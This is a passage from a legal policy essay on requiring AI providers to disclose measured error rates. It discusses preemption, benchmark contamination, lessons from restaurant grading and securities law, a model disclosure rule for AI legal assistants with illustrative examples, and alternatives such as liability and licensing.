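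The order can't cancel state laws by itself because a president doesn't have that power. The administration has to win in court, persuade Congress, or find an agency with the power to act. The government would have to sue state by state (New York Law Journal, 2025), and Berman and Oberfield (2025) called the prospects of such suits an open question. The FCC's authority is doubtful too. Congress created the agency to regulate communication by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it power over what an AI developer publishes about its models.

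The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework that would override many state AI laws. Congress has been reluctant to go that far. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kristen Gonzalez, who was later the Senate sponsor of A3411B's companion bill when it passed, opposed the moratorium in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium* (Gonzalez, 2025). The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, and Congress has not passed a general ban since.

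States have kept legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the executive order, and Berman and Oberfield described her signing as an ostensible act of defiance. Her veto of A3411B eleven months later therefore doesn't suggest that she opposes AI disclosure in general.

Providers would have good reason to prefer one federal standard to 50 state ones, since a test that met Texas's requirements might not meet New York's. Buyers could also compare products more easily if every provider used the same metric. But the First Amendment binds the federal government as much as the states, so a federal standard would have to pass the same constitutional tests. Its content would matter even more than a state's, because a federal rule that required only the warning "can make mistakes" and overrode stricter state rules would prevent every state from requiring an error rate.

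## How a reliability disclosure rule for AI could be built

A US legislature could probably require AI providers to publish measured error rates, but it would still have to decide whether such a rule would do any good. The case for a rule modeled on securities disclosure has five premises:

1. A test can measure a product's reliability well enough to predict what its users will experience.
2. Providers know more about that reliability than users do, or can find out more cheaply.
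3. Someone will read the disclosure and act on it.
4. The threat of liability will lead providers to write specific statements and not defensive ones.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, including the risk that providers publish less than they do now.

All five face serious objections. Careful drafting can meet some of them.

### Measuring what users will experience

An AI product may do worse in an office than it did on a test. One reason is contamination. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which often includes the questions and answers of well-known tests, so a model can score well from memory.

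*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded 100 questions from a standard knowledge test, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average and by 19.8 points on the law questions. The law result comes from few questions, and memorization may not explain all of it, because rewording can make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that on one test, even models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions.

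Their main result is more reassuring. They ranked 47 publicly released models by their scores on the original questions of four tests, then on reworded ones. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. But these were older models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November paper covering 20 tests, reports that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers, and that denying them credit for those questions changed the ranking. The newer result is probably the better guide to products now on sale. Even a correct ranking may help a law firm choose between two assistants, but a lawyer deciding how many answers to check needs the actual error rate.

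Testers also often send questions to a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, while most people use a chat product built around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tried to close the gap by changing the API's settings and by adding the hidden instructions that chat products are thought to use, but neither worked reliably.

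A rule can deal with both problems by requiring providers to use new questions to test the product they sell. Rewording old questions is not enough. Xiao and Cheng examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a reworded version of a test. Comparing the models' scores on the original and reworded questions did not reveal this training, but testing them on newly written questions did.

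Variation between tasks is a harder problem. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) points out that a "poetry" test may not include any haiku prompts. An average over legal questions can also hide differences between types of question. Suppose the fictional provider runs a larger test, with 700 questions on federal law and 300 on state procedure, and the assistant again gets 18% wrong. If it gets 12% wrong on federal law and 32% on state procedure, the average is correct (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 32 = 18). But a firm that handles only state procedure will see nearly twice as many errors as it expected.

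An average also hides whether errors are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running every task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the product gets a given task right, then

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time. One is always right on 80 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of being right on each question, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The first assistant's provider could look for a pattern in the 20 questions and warn lawyers about it. The second has no weak topics to warn about, but a lawyer could catch many of its errors by asking the same question again.

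A disclosure rule should also account for the severity of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A legal assistant that misspells a name in 4% of its answers is much safer than one that invents a precedent in 4% of them, so a disclosure should count invented precedents separately.

A good test of a specialist product should predict users' experience if it covers customers' actual tasks. This is less realistic for a general chatbot, whose users ask about almost anything. A regulator could still require separate results for a few subjects where errors do the most damage, such as medicine, law and personal finance.

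### What providers know

Providers know more than users about how they built a product, but they don't necessarily know how often it is wrong. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules can demand information developers can't produce, such as a forecast of a system's effects or an explanation of why it gave a particular answer. A law firm may have better evidence of an assistant's errors than the provider does, because the firm finds out when a judge can't locate a case the assistant cited.

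However, a provider can count errors without understanding their causes, and this takes much less work than having each customer count them. If a lawyer needs six minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers takes 100 hours. The provider has to do this once, whereas 1,000 law firms testing the assistant separately would spend 100,000 hours.

Outsiders also have less access than providers. Wang and colleagues needed 11 accounts and limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. They also couldn't be certain that the chat products used the same model versions as the APIs, which a provider can look up.

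### Who reads a disclosure

Most investors never read a prospectus, but securities disclosure can still help them because analysts study the filings and investors who trade on the analysis move the share price. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Justice Harry Blackmun quoted an earlier judge who called the market "the unpaid agent of the investor".

Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, feared that investors would not need to read disclosures if they could ignore them and still recover damages. This is less of a worry with professional investors, who can make money by reading a filing before others do, but no such professionals set the price of a chatbot subscription.

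Guha and colleagues mention two other advantages of securities markets: well-funded plaintiffs who can sue over misstatements, and buyers with plenty of alternatives. The chatbot market mostly lacks such plaintiffs. Its users do have alternatives, though a law firm that has built an assistant into its document system can't switch as easily.

The best-known critics of disclosure doubt that it helps ordinary people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, surveyed research on loans, medical consent, contract terms and other fields, and concluded that mandatory disclosure regularly fails. For it to succeed, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. People also receive too many disclosures to master them all, even if they could master any one of them. Ben-Shahar (2014)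 went further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their criticism of disclosure does fit a notice like "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and the experiments on such notices mostly support it. It is less convincing for professionals, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about novices facing unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. A lawyer who uses the same assistant 20 times a day makes the same small decision each time and can use the same error rate for it.

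### Grades in restaurant windows

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's hygiene grade cards for restaurants. The county began issuing the cards after inspections in January 1998, and most of its cities soon made restaurants display them in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but that afterward an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness appeared to fall by 20%.

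The illness finding has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that Southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before the cards appeared, and that illness then fell across the region. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighboring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there. After the original study, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading.

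Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still evidence that customers respond to simple grades. But their correction makes the higher scores harder to interpret. Inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to rule this out. Without that evidence, it is uncertain how much cleaner the kitchens became.

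An AI grade could mislead people in a similar way if providers learned to do well on the test without making fewer errors in practice. Providers could also avoid difficult work by having their AI assistants decline hard questions. Ho and colleagues cite a study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. Report cards for nursing homes led patients to choose better-rated homes, but the effect was minimal.

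Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, did not expect grades to suit every market (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He doubted that they would work for health plans, since some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price. He also thought that plans might change their behavior to get a good grade even if the criteria were poor. Chatbot users' needs differ at least as much as patients' needs do. Almost everyone wants a restaurant to be clean, but a novelist may not mind if a chatbot invents facts. This is a good reason to publish separate figures for separate uses instead of a single grade for each chatbot.

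### Business buyers, insurers and testers

A large law firm can afford to have someone read a one-page test report before it signs a contract. It can also write the result into the contract, for example by demanding a refund if a retest finds more than 25% of answers wrong. To judge that figure, the firm would want to know how often a junior lawyer gets the same questions wrong. Tests often leave out this comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of research papers on language model tests, found that 146 papers included a human baseline and 305 did not.

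Insurers are another possible audience. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas responded to higher premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements. A malpractice insurer could likewise ask which AI assistant a law firm uses and charge more for an unreliable one. But Tomei and colleagues also note that many AI products share the same underlying models. One bad release could therefore lead to claims from hundreds of law firms at once, which is a difficult risk to insure.

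Independent testers could compare a provider's figure with their own results and publicize any large difference. They might also need information that the public shouldn't have. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report some safety information only to governments, other developers and independent experts. The paper is about severe risks to public safety, but a similar arrangement would suit the questions in a reliability test, because the test is useless if models can learn the answers in advance.

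Ordinary users would benefit indirectly if they used the same product as the expert readers. For example, if law firms demanded fewer invented cases, the provider might improve the model behind both its business and consumer products. But it could also sell a more reliable version only to businesses. Someone will therefore probably read and act on disclosures about professional products, but this is much less likely for consumer products. Consumers would probably gain more from answers that signal uncertainty accurately than from disclosures.

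### Liability and vague warnings

Courts seem to have rewarded boilerplate in securities filings, so copying the whole system would probably make the warnings on AI products longer but not better. Financial statements are a better model for AI reliability than risk factors, because a company that reports false revenue can't protect itself by warning that revenue may vary, and accounting rules specify what counts as revenue. Under a rule modeled on financial reporting, a provider would be liable for testing improperly or misreporting the results, and extra warnings wouldn't protect it. A wrong answer or a high error rate would not in itself be a violation.

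If the rule also required providers to describe their products' weaknesses in general terms, disclosures would become vague again, because a cautious lawyer would list every area of law. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier worry that too low a standard of materiality would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". An AI rule could avoid this by requiring providers to list only the five types of task with the highest measured error rates.

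### Costs and the risk of silence

At $300 an hour, 100 hours of marking would cost the fictional provider $30,000. If writing the questions cost the same amount, the whole test would cost $60,000. Spread over 1,000 law firms, that is $60 each, so the test would pay for itself if it saved each firm 12 minutes of unnecessary checking by a $300-an-hour lawyer.

But for a start-up with 20 customers, the same test would cost $3,000 per customer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rules favor large companies for this reason. Guha and colleagues share the concern and add that paperwork for every release could delay updates that fix errors. Securities law has lighter requirements for smaller companies, but a small company's AI legal assistant can cause someone to lose a case just as easily as a large company's. Giving small providers cheap access to a shared test would be better than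 exempting them.

A rule could also lead providers to publish less. They currently release many test results voluntarily, and they might stop if any number could lead to a lawsuit. A mandatory report would preserve the most important figures but not the unusual experiments, which can be very informative. The rule could therefore exempt providers from liability for research results they publish voluntarily, unless they knew the results were false or misleading.

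Disclosure can also weaken other protections. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that courts are more willing to strike down an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, so a company that discloses the term in the approved form may become safer from lawsuits. A provider that published its error rate could similarly argue that its customers accepted the risk. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which advisers felt more comfortable giving biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

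The benefits of a reliability disclosure rule seem likely to exceed the costs for products that many professionals use for similar tasks, but not for small or experimental ones. This is a guess, because no one has tried such a rule for AI. A legislature could reduce the risk by starting with one profession.

### A model rule

A rule for legal assistants, which regulators could adapt for medicine or finance, might have these parts:

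1. For each main type of use, the provider reports how many test questions the product answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. The headline figure is wrong answers as a share of answers given. A partly correct answer counts as wrong if it could mislead a lawyer who relied on it.
2. The provider separately reports how many answers cited a source that does not exist, and how often answers at each level of stated confidence were right.
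3. The test uses the product that customers receive, with the same settings and tools, on new questions that resemble customers' own.
4. The report names the version and the date of the test. The provider retests every six months, and sooner if a change to the product is likely to move the headline figure by more than 5 percentage points.
5. An outside auditor repeats part of the test.
6. A senior executive certifies that the report is accurate and that the company knows of no other result that makes it misleading.
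7. A safe harbor protects projections that have a reasonable basis, but not measured results. General warnings protect neither.
8. Publishing the report is not a defense to any other legal claim.

The three counts in the first part let readers calculate any of the competing error rates, whereas the EU's AI Act lets providers choose their metric. The rule would be most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it required companies to disclose only measured facts.

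Lawyers could use the confidence figures to judge whether the assistant's labels are useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the fictional assistant's "90% certain" and "99% certain" labels in its first test score 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.5 that random labels would score.

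The threshold for retesting is 5 points because two tests of 1,000 questions can easily differ by nearly 4 points through chance alone. A lower threshold would make providers republish their figures because of noise.

A disclosure rule needs audits, as the history of food labels shows. According to Guha and colleagues, US regulators stopped randomly sampling food products to check their labels. In 1994, a government watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. An AI audit could be fairly small. If a provider reports that 20% of its answers are wrong and the true figure is 30%, an auditor who checks 200 new answers should find about 60 errors, not the 40 expected from the reported rate. If the reported rate were correct, fewer than one in 1,000 such audits would find that many errors.

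Ensuring that the auditor is independent is harder, because an auditor that the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but Guha and colleagues warn that no US agency is currently well placed to audit AI, so even assigning auditors would require new staff.

Certification would make it difficult for executives to claim that they hadn't known about a bad test. Sanctions could depend on fault. A provider that made an honest spreadsheet error would have to correct the figure and offer refunds, while one that acted carelessly or dishonestly would also pay a penalty. Customers would still have to prove that they relied on the figure. A rule could presume reliance if the false figure was on the sales page when they subscribed, and let the provider rebut this. The presumption would be weaker than the one in *Basic*, which presumes that investors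 relied on a false statement through its effect on the share price, but refunding subscription fees is also a much smaller remedy than compensating investors for their losses.

The safe harbor would let a provider announce a target for its next version without promising to reach it. Unlike the 1995 statute, it would require a reasonable basis for the target. Any claim about a product already on sale would count as a claim about the present and fall outside the safe harbor.

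The rule would also need a clear scope. Guha and colleagues report that Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI for a federal inventory, while New York City officials feared that rules on automated decisions would cover "every calculator and Excel document". A regulator could avoid defining AI by covering any software sold to answer legal questions.

### Three disclosures for the assistant

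Suppose the test of 1,000 questions was a proper one, with new questions and the product's normal settings. The provider could describe its assistant in several ways. The first is boilerplate:

> "The assistant uses advanced AI and may produce inaccurate or incomplete output. Customers should verify all output before relying on it."

The warning is true, but it would not count as a report, so the provider would be breaking the rule until it published one. It also wouldn't protect any other claim the provider made. Under current securities law, by contrast, leaving out the error rate would usually be safe.

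A specific disclosure might read:

> "In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 on 1,000 new questions based on those that law firms ask. It answered 700 correctly and 180 wrongly, and declined 120. So 20% of its answers were wrong, with error rates of 13% on federal law and 38% on state procedure. Twenty-five answers cited a case that does not exist. Answers labeled '90% certain' were right 75% of the time. We expect fewer than 15% of answers to be wrong by June 2027, if we finish a search tool for state court rules by March."

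This would comply if the auditor confirmed the results and an executive certified them. If the assistant missed its June target, the safe harbor would protect the provider as long as it had a reasonable basis for the projection, such as results from a prototype of the search tool. It would not protect the provider if the 20% figure was false.

The disclosure would also help lawyers decide what to check. Suppose a lawyer has 50 answers on federal law and 50 on state procedure, about 26 of them wrong, and has time to check half. The lawyer would find about 13 errors by checking at random, but about 19 by checking all the answers on state procedure.

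The third disclosure is specific but misleading:

> "In a November 2026 test of 500 legal questions, version 3.2 gave a wrong answer to only 4%."

A provider could truthfully report that its assistant got 4% of 500 test questions wrong and still mislead customers. Suppose the provider used a setting unavailable to customers that made the assistant decline 300 of the questions. The assistant got 20 of the other 200 wrong, so 10% of its answers were wrong. Suppose also that the questions came from an old federal law exam that anyone can find online, and that the provider did not report a second test of 1,000 questions.

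The provider would break the rule in several ways, and an executive who certified the report while knowing about the larger test would face a penalty. Under existing law, investors or customers could call the same statement a half-truth, but they would first have to find out what the provider had left out. Under the model rule, a reader would notice at once that the report didn't give the number of declined questions.

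### Product liability, minimum standards and licensing

Disclosure does little for people who never see it, such as a client whose lawyer relies on a case the AI invented. Product liability could help them by making the provider pay for harm that a defective product causes. It also gives the provider a reason to reduce errors even if customers don't read the disclosures.

Courts can demand more care from AI providers without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most other tugboats also lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a provider couldn't excuse poor testing by showing that its competitors tested just as poorly. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can therefore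 already carry weight in negligence cases.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small errors. A lawyer who wastes an hour on a wrong answer won't sue, and if the lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, the provider will blame the lawyer for not checking it. Full liability for every error could also drive useful products off the market. An assistant that gets 20% of its answers wrong may still save time for a lawyer who checks them, but its provider couldn't afford to insure every case it was used in. Liability would work better alongside disclosure, because the test reports would be evidence of what the provider knew.

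Minimum performance standards would protect people who neither read disclosures nor sue. A regulator could ban the sale of AI legal assistants that get more than 10% of their answers wrong. But an error rate that is tolerable for one user can be dangerous for another. A lawyer can check an answer about an eviction notice, while a tenant without a lawyer may just act on it. Any single limit would be too strict for the lawyer or too lax for the tenant. Providers could also meet the limit by making their products decline more questions. A minimum standard makes more sense where users can't check the result and errors are hard to reverse, as with software that calculates drug doses.

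Licensing is the most demanding alternative because a provider would need official approval before selling its product. It could keep a dangerous product off the market, which disclosure can't. But the regulator would have to review new versions as they appeared. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month review of the older model would have ended after the company replaced it. Licensing also tends to favor large companies that can afford the process. A disclosure rule can have the same effect if it is too expensive, and Guha and colleagues warn that it may then become a licensing scheme in practice. Comparable test reports would help a regulator decide which products, if any, need a license or a minimum standard.
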